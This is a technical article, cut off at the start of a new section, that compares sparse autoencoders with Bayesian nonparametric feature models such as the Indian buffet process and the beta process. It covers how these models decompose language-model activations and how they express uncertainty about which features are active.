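# Bayesian nonparametric feature models as alternatives to sparse autoencoders

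## What sparse autoencoders report and what a Bayesian model would add

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. For each piece of text, the SAE gives every feature a number, which is zero when the feature is off and positive when it is on. Bayesian nonparametric feature models come from statistics and attempt the same decomposition, but they infer the number of features from the data, whereas the designer of an SAE fixes it beforehand. They also give each feature a probability of being active.

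### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely has a meaning of its own. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They looked for meaning in directions instead, and wrote the activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum:

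$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i$ is the amount of that direction present in $x$. The directions are called atoms, and the full set of them is the dictionary. A feature in this sense is a mathematical object, whereas a concept is a property that people name, such as deception. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature interpretable only when its values track the presence of a single concept, which the equation does not guarantee.

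A space of 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs more. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that the vocabulary alone has over fifty thousand tokens, while the space has a few thousand dimensions at most. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but cautioned that it was unclear how much of this would generalise to real ones.

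Superposition causes interference between features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case. Two on/off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the network stores only $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second is wrong only when both are on, because then $h = 0$, just as when both are off. If the features are rare, this almost never happens, so sharing the dimension causes few errors. But when $h = 0$, no decoder can tell the two cases apart. It can at best give the probability of each, which a decoder that outputs two zeros does not do. If each feature is on in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, then both are on in 1% of inputs and neither in 81%, so when $h = 0$ the probability that both are on is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

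At realistic sizes, feature directions must overlap substantially. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that, for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with the others sum to at least 6.1 on average, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. If all features were active at similar strength, the interference would outweigh the signal. Recovery is possible because few features are active at any one token, so most of the overlaps are multiplied by zero.

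### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix and adds a bias, which gives a vector of scores $s = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$, one per feature. A sparsifying rule then sets most scores to zero and leaves the feature activations $f$. The decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ across a large body of text. Bricken and colleagues trained on eight billion activation vectors.

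Four sparsifying rules are in common use. Bricken and colleagues cut off negative scores (a function called ReLU) and added an L1 penalty, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength:

$$f_i = \max(0, s_i), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The penalty pushes weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones, which harms the reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped it in favour of TopK, which keeps a set number of scores per token:

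$$f_i = s_i \text{ if } s_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest, else } 0, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and penalises the number of active features, written $\lVert f\rVert_0$ or L0:

$$f_i = s_i \text{ if } s_i > \theta_i, \text{ else } 0, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_0$$

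"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" argues for a separate threshold because scores are often slightly positive when the feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias would remove them but would also understate every true activation. A separate threshold removes them and leaves the scores above it unchanged.

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed, relaxes TopK by pooling the competition over a batch of $n$ tokens:

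$$f_{ij} = s_{ij} \text{ if } s_{ij} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest in the batch, else } 0, \qquad L = \lVert X - \hat{X}\rVert^2$$

Some tokens then get a single active feature and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch competition, so that the result for a token does not depend on its neighbours in the batch. (Both TopK versions also add a small extra loss term to revive atoms that have stopped activating.)

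Under all four rules the designer chooses the width of the dictionary and sets the level of sparsity, either directly through $k$ or indirectly through $\lambda$, so none of the figures below is an estimate of how many features a model has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the same layer of 512 neurons. Dictionaries grew much larger in 2024. Gao and colleagues fitted 16 million atoms to GPT-4, and they cite a dictionary of 34 million from Templeton and colleagues, in which only 12 million atoms were still activating. Recent dictionaries are often smaller. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses widths from 16,384 to 524,288 on Gemma-2-2B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models,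 with targets of 80 and 160 active features per token.

Reconstruction error cannot supply one either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own atom, but would reveal no structure. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that a poor choice of sparsity also makes SAEs mix features. An SAE with too few active features blends correlated features into one atom, and one with too many settles on degenerate solutions. The paper concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

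### Magnitudes without confidence

An SAE activation is the amount of an atom that goes into the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accurately call these values "feature magnitudes". An activation of 3 does not indicate more confidence that the feature is present than an activation of 1 does. If a feature has a threshold of 1.00, a score of 1.01 produces an output of 1.01, while a score of 0.99 produces 0, the same output as a score of −5. The output includes no measure of uncertainty, even when the score is this close to the threshold.

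Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They paraphrased sentences and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase, using a TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms and $k = 128$ on the older language model GPT-2. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. One feature took the last of the 128 places by a margin of 0.022, then fell to rank 155 and dropped out after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. A feature can thus drop out because other features outrank it, even when most of the evidence for it remains.

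The scores therefore contain information about reliability that the on/off output discards. But the distance to the cutoff is only a rough guide and can't replace a probability. Its scale differs between SAEs, and some of the features that dropped out may encode the exact wording, so a paraphrase should switch them off. Tuning by reconstruction makes the problem worse. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the survival rate of rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

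Confidence estimates would be most useful when SAEs are used to discover concepts nobody had specified, because there are no labelled examples against which to check a borderline activation. Peng and colleagues argue that discovery is the strength of SAEs, and that simpler classifiers are usually better at detecting a concept named in advance.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Bayesian statistics expresses such doubt as probability. The prior is the probability of a claim before seeing the data, the posterior is its probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them:

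$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{active})\,P(\text{active})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{active})\,P(\text{active}) + P(\text{data} \mid \text{inactive})\,P(\text{inactive})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score passes its threshold in 90% of the inputs where the feature is truly active and in 2% of those where it is not. For a feature with a prior of 1%, and then for one with a prior of 10%, a pass gives

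$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90} \approx 0.83$$

After the same pass, the rare feature is probably absent and the common one is probably present, but an SAE would output the same activation for both. A feature's inclusion probability is the posterior probability that it is active in a given input.

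### The prior inside the L1 penalty

It would be wrong to think of the SAE as free of priors. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read the SAE loss as a piece of Bayesian inference, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, write out the derivation. Leave the offset aside and assume that an activation vector is a weighted sum of atoms plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Assume also that each $f_i$ has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-\nu|f_i|}$: a sharp peak at zero and a tail on either side. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the negative logarithm of the posterior is

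$$-\log p(f \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Df\rVert^2 + \nu \sum_i |f_i| + \text{constant}$$

where $D$ is the dictionary. Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ gives the ReLU SAE's loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\nu$. Minimising that loss therefore finds the highest point of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and discards everything else about the distribution. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) arrives at the same loss from a different starting point, with an exponential prior, which is the positive half of a Laplace.

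A case with one atom shows what is lost by keeping only the MAP estimate. Let $s$ be the component of $x$ along the atom, and let $f$ be zero or positive, as in an SAE. The posterior for $f$ is then a bell curve centered at $s - \sigma^2\nu$ and cut off below zero. The MAP estimate is $\max(0, s - \sigma^2\nu)$, which is a ReLU with a negative bias, and the subtraction is the shrinkage that Gao and colleagues complained of. If $\sigma$ and $\nu$ are both 1, a component of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0 and a component of 1.1 gives 0.1, so by the MAP estimate the first input lacks the feature and the second has it. Yet the two posteriors are nearly the same, with means of 0.76 and 0.84 and standard deviations of about 0.6.

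With a Laplace prior, even the full posterior would not yield an inclusion probability. The prior is continuous and gives no probability to exactly zero, so every feature is active in every input, if only faintly. The zeros in the output come from using the posterior's peak as the estimate. The probability that a feature is active can fall strictly between 0 and 1 only if the prior places positive probability on exactly zero, as a spike-and-slab prior does.

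The priors that Lubana and colleagues derive for the other rules do allow exact zeros. TopK's prior makes every set of $k$ features equally likely. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number of active features vary, but again treat all sets of a given size alike. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens therefore has the same prior probability of being active as one that occurs once in ten, although this difference in frequency moved the answer from 0.31 to 0.83 above. All four rules also treat tokens as independent. That assumption is badly wrong, since Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector in the language models they examined. A Bayesian model that treats tokens as independent makes the same error, and its probabilities will be overconfident. But its prior is explicit, so people can inspect and change it.

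The encoder also only approximates the MAP estimate. Finding the true estimate would take a separate optimisation for each activation vector. Instead, the encoder uses a learned function to predict it in one step, which is called amortized inference, and the prediction can fall short of the optimum. Amortized methods in Bayesian statistics usually predict a distribution, but, as Mencattini and colleagues observe, the SAE's encoder predicts only the coefficients.

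### Four kinds of uncertainty

An SAE omits four kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. The first is uncertainty about which features are active in a given input, which an inclusion probability would express. The second is uncertainty about how strongly an active feature is present. This matters for a monitor that raises an alarm above some level, because an activation of 2 could mean "between 1.9 and 2.1" or "between 0.5 and 4".

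The number of features is also uncertain, but an SAE's designer picks it by hand. A nonparametric prior does not fix this number in advance. The best-known such prior is the Indian buffet process, which *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) summarises as giving each observation an unlimited list of on/off entries.

Finally, the dictionary itself may be wrong. A second training run can return a different set of atoms. Shi and colleagues distinguish reading a feature's values from recovering its true direction, and the values can be readable even when the direction is not recoverable. The derivation above held $D$ fixed, so an inclusion probability of 0.95 is conditional on these being the right atoms. Even if they are, the probability is about a direction in activation space, and a posterior over activations cannot determine whether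 "deception" is a good name for that direction.

These uncertainties can be hard to separate. If a dictionary holds two nearly parallel atoms where the network has one feature, either atom explains the activation vector about equally well when the feature is on, and once one is included, the other isn't needed. A correct posterior may then give each atom an inclusion probability near 50% but assign a probability near 100% to one of the two being active. Reading the probabilities one atom at a time would make this uncertainty about the dictionary look like uncertainty about the input.

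## Choosing a prior that lets the number of features grow

A Bayesian alternative to the SAE starts from a generative model, which describes how the data could have arisen. For activation vectors, the model usually draws a dictionary of features, selects a few of them for each token, gives each selected feature a strength, and adds noise. Inference then uses the activation vectors to estimate the dictionary and which features are active on each token. The prior on these selections determines how many features the model can use and how fast that number grows with the data.

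### The generative model and the spike-and-slab prior

Paisley and Carin (2009), in *Nonparametric Factor Analysis with Beta Process Priors*, wrote the model as

$$x_n = \sum_k z_{nk}\, w_{nk}\, \phi_k + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $x_n$ is the activation vector of token $n$, $z_{nk}$ is 1 if feature $k$ is on and 0 if it is off, $w_{nk}$ is its strength, $\phi_k$ is its atom and $\varepsilon_n$ is noise. The product $z_{nk}w_{nk}$ corresponds to the SAE's activation $f_i$, and the offset $b$ disappears if one subtracts the mean from the data. A typical set of priors, with $\sim$ for "has the distribution", is

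$$z_{nk} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_k), \quad w_{nk} \sim N(0, \tau^2), \quad \phi_k \sim N(0, I/D), \quad \varepsilon_n \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

so feature $k$ is on with probability $\pi_k$, its frequency. $D$ is the number of entries in the activation vector. The factor $1/D$, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, also use, gives each atom a length close to one. Nothing here limits the number of atoms to $D$, which leaves room for superposition.

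The product $z_{nk}w_{nk}$ has a spike-and-slab prior:

$$z_{nk}w_{nk} \sim (1-\pi_k)\,\delta_0 + \pi_k\, N(0,\tau^2)$$

The spike $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on exactly zero, and the slab spreads its probability over the other values. In the case of a single atom, suppose that the noise has variance 1 and the slab has variance 9. The component $s$ of the activation vector along the atom then has variance 1 when the feature is off and 10 when it is on, so Bayes' rule gives

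$$P(z = 1 \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, N(s; 0, 10)}{\pi\, N(s; 0, 10) + (1-\pi)\, N(s; 0, 1)}$$

For a feature on in 1% of tokens, a component of 3 gives an inclusion probability of 0.15 and a component of 4 gives 0.81. For a feature on in 10% of tokens, the same components give 0.67 and 0.98. The probability rises gradually with the component and is higher for more common features.

A Gaussian slab allows negative strengths, unlike an SAE. If a network stores two features as opposite directions, this model can represent them as one feature whose strength takes either sign. A slab restricted to positive values would avoid this but make the formulas less convenient.

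All tokens share the frequency $\pi_k$. This keeps some atoms common, so many tokens contribute evidence about the same direction. Paisley and Carin consider a model without switches, in which every strength has its own sparsity-inducing prior. As the number of atoms grows without limit, that model uses all of them equally rarely, and no two tokens share any.

### Deriving the Indian buffet process

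Suppose first that the dictionary has $K$ atoms. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, give each frequency a beta distribution, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha/K,\, 1)$$

The mean probability that a feature is active is $(\alpha/K)/(1+\alpha/K)$, or roughly $\alpha/K$ when $K$ is large, so each feature becomes rarer as the dictionary gets wider. The expected number of active features per token is $K$ times this mean, or $\alpha/(1+\alpha/K)$, which approaches $\alpha$ as $K$ grows. Since the features are independent, the number active at one token follows a binomial distribution, which approaches a Poisson distribution with mean and variance $\alpha$.

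Now take the tokens in order, and suppose that feature $k$ was on in $m_k$ of the first $n-1$. The posterior for $\pi_k$ is another beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha/K + m_k,\; n - m_k)$, and its mean is the probability that the feature is on at token $n$:

$$P(z_{nk}=1 \mid \text{earlier tokens}) = \frac{m_k + \alpha/K}{n + \alpha/K}$$

As $K \to \infty$, this probability approaches $m_k/n$ for a feature that has already appeared. For a feature that has never appeared, it is about $\alpha/(Kn)$, which goes to zero. But there are about $K$ such features, so the number of new features has a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha/n$ in the limit.

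The limit is the Indian buffet process (IBP), which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced in 2005 and later surveyed in *The Indian Buffet Process* (2011). Its name comes from a story in which customers (here, tokens) choose dishes (features). The first customer takes a Poisson($\alpha$) number of dishes. Customer $n$ takes each previously tried dish $k$ with probability $m_k/n$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson($\alpha/n$) number of new dishes. In a simulation by Ghahramani and colleagues with $\alpha = 10$, the first customer tried 17 dishes, and the second tried 7 of those and 3 new ones.

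The order of the tokens appears to matter in this story, but it doesn't. The probability of any one on/off table goes to zero as $K$ grows, because the same features can occupy the columns in ever more ways. Ghahramani and colleagues therefore pool all tables that differ only in the order of their columns. The probability of such a group, $[Z]$, has a finite limit:

$$P([Z]) = e^{-\alpha H_N}\,\alpha^{K_+} \left(\prod_h \frac{1}{K_h!}\right) \prod_{k=1}^{K_+} \frac{1}{m_k \binom{N}{m_k}}$$

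$K_+$ is the number of features that appear at least once in $N$ tokens, and $K_h$ is the number of features with a particular on/off pattern $h$ across those tokens. $H_N$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, and $\binom{N}{m_k}$ is the number of ways to choose $m_k$ of the $N$ tokens. Shuffling the tokens changes none of these quantities, a property called exchangeability. Exchangeability simplifies inference because the algorithm can treat any token as the last to arrive. The assumption is false for text, since neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent.

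### The frequencies behind the buffet

The buffet scheme contains no frequencies because its derivation averages over them. In *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, Thibaux and Jordan (2007) identified the beta process as the distribution that restores them. It draws infinitely many atoms, each with its own frequency. Given those frequencies, the tokens are independent, and each switch is a separate coin flip.

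*Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes* (James, 2014) describes feature frequencies as random points between 0 and 1, with density $\alpha/s$ at frequency $s$. The expected number of features with frequencies between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is therefore $\alpha \ln(s_2/s_1)$. Each tenfold range of frequencies contains the same number of features on average, about 115 when $\alpha = 50$.

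A third form lists the frequencies from largest to smallest. Teh, Görür and Ghahramani (2007), in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*, derived it by repeatedly breaking a piece off a stick of length one:

$$u_j \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, 1), \qquad \pi_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} u_j$$

Each $u_j$ has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha = 50$, each frequency is on average about 2% lower than the one before, and the thousandth has an expected value of 2.5 in a billion.

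The stick-breaking form also lets us calculate the error from keeping only the first $I$ features. *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Williamson, 2015) shows that the number of active features missed at a token is Poisson with mean $\alpha\pi_I$. With $\alpha = 50$, 500 features kept, and $\pi_{500}$ at its expected value, about one token in 400 would lose an active feature, and the lost features would always be among the rarest.

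### How many features the prior implies

The total number of features in $N$ tokens is a sum of independent Poisson numbers with means $\alpha, \alpha/2, \alpha/3$ and so on. It is therefore Poisson too, with mean

$$\mathbb{E}[K_+] = \alpha H_N \approx \alpha(\ln N + 0.577)$$

For $\alpha = 50$ and a billion tokens, this comes to $50 \times 21.30 \approx 1{,}065$ features, with a standard deviation of 33. An SAE of modest width has 16,384 atoms, more than 400 standard deviations above that mean. So a prior that sets no upper limit on the number of features can still put nearly all its probability on a narrow range.

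Estimating $\alpha$ from the data would not solve this. In the formula for $P([Z])$, $\alpha$ appears only in the factors $\alpha^{K_+}$ and $e^{-\alpha H_N}$, so given the switches, its estimate depends on the total number of features and not on how many are on at each token. A dictionary of 16,384 features would give an estimate of about $16{,}384/21.3 \approx 769$, whereas He and colleagues trained their Qwen3 SAEs to have 80 or 160 active features per token.

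The one-parameter IBP also makes tokens share many features. If a feature is on at the first token, it is on at the second with probability 1/2. By exchangeability the same holds for any pair of tokens, so with $\alpha = 50$ two randomly chosen tokens share 25 features on average. That seems far too many for a token from a line of Python and a token from a sentence about cheese.

Ghahramani and colleagues separated the two quantities by adding a second parameter, $\beta$:

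$$\pi_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha\beta/K,\, \beta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[K_+] = \alpha \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\beta}{\beta+n-1}$$

In the buffet scheme, token $n$ now takes an existing feature with probability $m_k/(\beta+n-1)$ and a Poisson number of new ones with mean $\alpha\beta/(\beta+n-1)$. Each token still has $\alpha$ features on average, and $\beta = 1$ gives back the original process. With $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, a billion tokens give about 690,800 features, but two tokens share only 0.05 features on average. The total is large because the prior makes almost every feature rare, including features for punctuation or common grammar that one would expect to recur constantly.

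### A power law for rare features

Growth remains logarithmic under both versions once $N$ is well above $\beta$. Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, added a third parameter, written here as $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. Token $n$ takes an existing feature with probability

$$\frac{m_k - \gamma}{\beta + n - 1}$$

and a Poisson number of new ones with mean

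$$\alpha\,\frac{\Gamma(1+\beta)\,\Gamma(n-1+\beta+\gamma)}{\Gamma(n+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The discount $\gamma$ hardly affects a feature with a million appearances, but it removes a large share of the probability from one with a single appearance. New features take up the difference. For large $n$ their rate falls as $n^{\gamma-1}$, which is slower than $1/n$, and the total grows as $N^\gamma$. The fraction of features with exactly $m$ appearances falls roughly as $m^{-1-\gamma}$, a power law like the one for word frequencies.

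These formulas give the following expected values for $\alpha = 50$, with $\beta = 1{,}000$ in the two-parameter version and $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ in the three-parameter version:

| Prior | Features in 1 billion tokens | Features in 10 billion tokens | Features on in exactly one of the first billion tokens | Features shared by two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter IBP | 1,065 | 1,180 | 50 | 25 |
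| Two-parameter IBP | 690,800 | 805,900 | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Three-parameter IBP | 3.6 million | 11.3 million | 1.8 million | 12.5 |

Only the power-law version combines a very large dictionary with features that recur often. The number of features is very sensitive to $\gamma$, rising from about 561,000 at $\gamma = 0.4$ to about 23 million at $\gamma = 0.6$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, half of the features would each be active on only one token, and one noisy activation vector is poor evidence for a new direction.

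Teh and Görür tested the prior on word occurrences in 20 internet newsgroups, with documents as the inputs and words as the features. They estimated $\gamma$ at 0.47, and data simulated from the fitted power-law model matched the frequencies of rare words much better than data from the two-parameter version. The power-law model was only slightly better at sorting documents by newsgroup, with 79.9% correct against 78.7% when trained on a fifth of the documents and no difference when trained on three fifths. Words are observed directly, so the experiment tested only the prior on the switches. It gives some reason to expect a long tail in a language model's features too, but it does not show that one exists or that $\gamma$ would be similar.

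The power-law version is also harder to use. Teh and Görür tried to derive it as the limit of a finite model, the way Ghahramani and colleagues had derived the simpler versions, but did not succeed. Generating its frequencies in decreasing order generally requires solving an integral numerically at each step.

### Controlling the number of features per token

All three versions give each token a Poisson number of features. With $\alpha = 50$, about 95% of tokens would have between 36 and 64 features. The counts in BatchTopK SAEs vary far more widely. Strong evidence can override the prior, but when it is unclear whether a feature is active, the prior will pull the token's count towards the wrong number.

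Doshi-Velez and Williamson explain why adjusting the frequencies can't fix this. If there are infinitely many possible features and each switches on independently given its frequency, the number of active features per token follows a Poisson distribution. Any other distribution requires dependence between features. For example, if every token has exactly $J$ active features and $J$ are already on, the rest must be off.

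Their restricted IBP accepts this dependence. It draws the count $J_n$ for token $n$ from any distribution $f$ that the user chooses, and then picks that many features:

$$J_n \sim f, \qquad P(z_n \mid \pi, J_n) \propto \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k}\right)^{z_{nk}} \quad \text{if } \sum_k z_{nk} = J_n, \text{ else } 0$$

If $f$ always returns the same number, the restricted IBP resembles the prior implicit in TopK but improves on it by favoring features with higher $\pi_k$. For example, if exactly one of two features is on, and their values of $\pi_k$ are 0.10 and 0.01, TopK's prior gives each a 50% chance of being the one that is on, while the restricted IBP gives them chances of 92% and 8%.

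Doshi-Velez and Williamson tested this on 500 artificial observations built from 15 features, where 400 observations contained 14 features and 100 contained only one. The ordinary IBP represented the 14-feature observations with a few generic features and often assigned none to the one-feature observations. The restricted version came much closer to the true features, but it had a large advantage because its prior limited each observation's feature count to within one of the true number. In another test, 80% of observations had one feature and the rest had a number drawn from a Poisson distribution. The restricted version predicted held-out data slightly worse than the IBP when the Poisson mean was 3, and consistently better when it was 6, 9 or 12. In this test, the better of its two variants was given only the group each observation belonged to, and the other was not given the group either.

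Nobody knows the true number of features at a token, so $f$ would have to be guessed or estimated. Computation is also harder, because the posterior for the frequencies is no longer a beta distribution. Tabulating the prior inclusion probabilities for every possible count takes time proportional to the cube of the dictionary's width, which is about 4.4 trillion for 16,384 atoms. Multiplying all the odds $\pi_k/(1-\pi_k)$ by the same constant does not change the model, so even unlimited data could not determine the individual values of $\pi_k$, and they should not be read as the frequencies of the features.

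### Beta process factor analysis in practice

Beta process factor analysis is Paisley and Carin's name for the full model, with the beta process as the prior on atoms and their frequencies. A computer cannot store infinitely many atoms, so they replace the process with a finite approximation:

$$\pi_k \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{a}{K},\; \frac{b(K-1)}{K}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Setting $a = \alpha\beta$ and $b = \beta$ recovers the two-parameter IBP as $K \to \infty$. The truncation $K$ is meant only as an upper bound on the number of features, so the user sets it higher than needed and, after fitting, discards the atoms that no input uses.

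This approach worked in small experiments. Before the beta process version, Ghahramani and colleagues applied a simpler IBP model, with switches but no strengths, to 100 noisy images of 6 by 6 pixels. Each image was a sum of up to four shapes. Their sampler started with one feature and recovered all four. Paisley and Carin generated 250 vectors of 25 dimensions from seven atoms. Their model had 100 atoms available but used only a few, and it accurately recovered which atoms made up each vector. On 2,500 handwritten digits, it also used fewer than the 100 available. The digits 3 and 5 both relied heavily on one atom, and a second atom distinguished them.

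Zhou and colleagues developed the model for photographs, where its main attraction was that it did not require the noise level or the number of active atoms in advance. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary Learning for Compressed Sensing MRI*, Huang, Paisley and colleagues (2013) cut a noisy image of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 36 pixels and set $K = 108$. The fitted model used fewer than 100 atoms, and the number per patch varied with the patch's complexity. It estimated the noise level at 20.43 on the 255-point brightness scale, where the true value was 20. On a measure where higher is better, the model scored 32.88 decibels. K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning method that must be given the noise level, scored 32.28 with the correct level and 28.94 with a level wrong by five.

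These scores measure how well each method removed noise. A photograph has no known set of true atoms, so the experiment cannot show that the model found the right ones. The dictionary also had fewer than three atoms per dimension. An SAE with 16,384 atoms on Gemma-2-2B has about seven per dimension, so its atoms must overlap far more.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the choice of $a$ and $b$ usually matters little. If feature $k$ is on in $n_k$ of $N$ inputs, the posterior for its frequency is

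$$\text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{a}{K} + n_k,\; \frac{b(K-1)}{K} + N - n_k\right)$$

and with enough data, the counts dominate. This is convincing for common features. For a feature that is on in three tokens, $a/K$ can be as large as the count itself: with $\alpha = 50$, $\beta = 1{,}000$ and $K = 16{,}384$, it is about 3.05.

Truncation causes a further problem with those settings. The infinite version of this prior implies 690,800 features in a billion tokens. Capped at 16,384, it implies that virtually every atom gets used and that most have similar frequencies, around 0.3%. The cap would then determine the number of features, and the prior would no longer favour rare ones. Even a cap of one million lowers the expected number to about 499,000. With the one-parameter prior, a cap of 16,384 lowers it only from 1,065 to about 1,031. Truncation therefore has little effect only if the cap $K$ is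 many times the number of features the prior implies, which for a language model could mean many millions of atoms. *Variational inference for stick-breaking beta process priors* (Paisley, Carin and Blei, 2011) gives a more formal check by deriving a bound on the difference between a truncated beta process and the infinite one.

### Recognising duplicate atoms

The beta process draws each atom independently from a continuous distribution, so two atoms are identical with probability zero. If a fitted dictionary contains two nearly parallel atoms, the model cannot treat them as duplicates of one atom and may split the inclusion probability between them.

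*Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, from September 2026, addresses the problem by changing the prior on the dictionary. It starts with a fixed number $M$ of candidate columns, which are the atoms, and generates them in sequence. With concentration parameter $\eta$, column $i$ is an exact copy of any particular earlier column with probability $1/(\eta+i-1)$, and otherwise a new draw:

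$$\phi_i \mid \phi_1, \dots, \phi_{i-1} \;\sim\; \frac{\eta}{\eta+i-1}\,G_0 + \frac{1}{\eta+i-1}\sum_{j<i}\delta_{\phi_j}$$

This is a Dirichlet process, which sorts items into groups and is the counterpart of the beta process. Columns in the same group are exactly equal, and the model merges them into one factor. New columns are drawn from $G_0$, which is a spike-and-slab on each entry, so a column can also be entirely zero and drop out.

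In simulations with 500 observations, the model correctly estimated the number of factors when the true number was 5 and when it was 10. One competing prior, which shrinks later columns towards zero but never removes them, gave estimates of 13 and 22. Another gave 4 and 10. The comparison did not include the beta process.

The model would need major changes before it could replace an SAE. Every factor contributes to every observation, so the model has no switches for individual inputs and gives no inclusion probabilities. It also defines the number of factors as the rank of a covariance matrix, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and this rules out superposition. Its sparsity applies to the entries of each atom, which is useful when each entry is a named gene, as in the paper's breast cancer data, but much less useful for the entries of an activation vector. Allowing exact copies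 could in principle be combined with a beta process on the switches, which would give both merging and inclusion probabilities.

### Choices of prior for activation vectors

The two-parameter beta process is the easiest starting point at scale because it has a simple finite version. The power-law version probably describes language better. The table lists what each prior controls and when it suits activation vectors.

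| Prior | What it controls | When it suits activations |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab with a fixed dictionary | Frequency and strength of each feature | The atoms already exist, for example from a trained SAE, and only the switches are in doubt |
| One-parameter IBP | $\alpha$ sets both the features per token and the total | Small tests; at a billion tokens it implies too few features and too much sharing |
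| Two-parameter IBP or beta process | $\alpha$ sets the features per token and $\beta$ the total | Large dictionaries in which most features are rare, with $K$ far above the implied total |
| Three-parameter IBP | $\gamma$ also sets how fast rare features accumulate | Data with both very common and very rare features, if one can estimate $\gamma$ well and afford harder computation |
| Restricted IBP | $f$ sets the distribution of features per token | Small dictionaries with real knowledge of how many features each token should have |
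| Dirichlet process on columns | Which atoms are exact duplicates | Finding redundant atoms when there are fewer factors than dimensions and inclusion probabilities are unnecessary |

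## Inferring which features are active in one input

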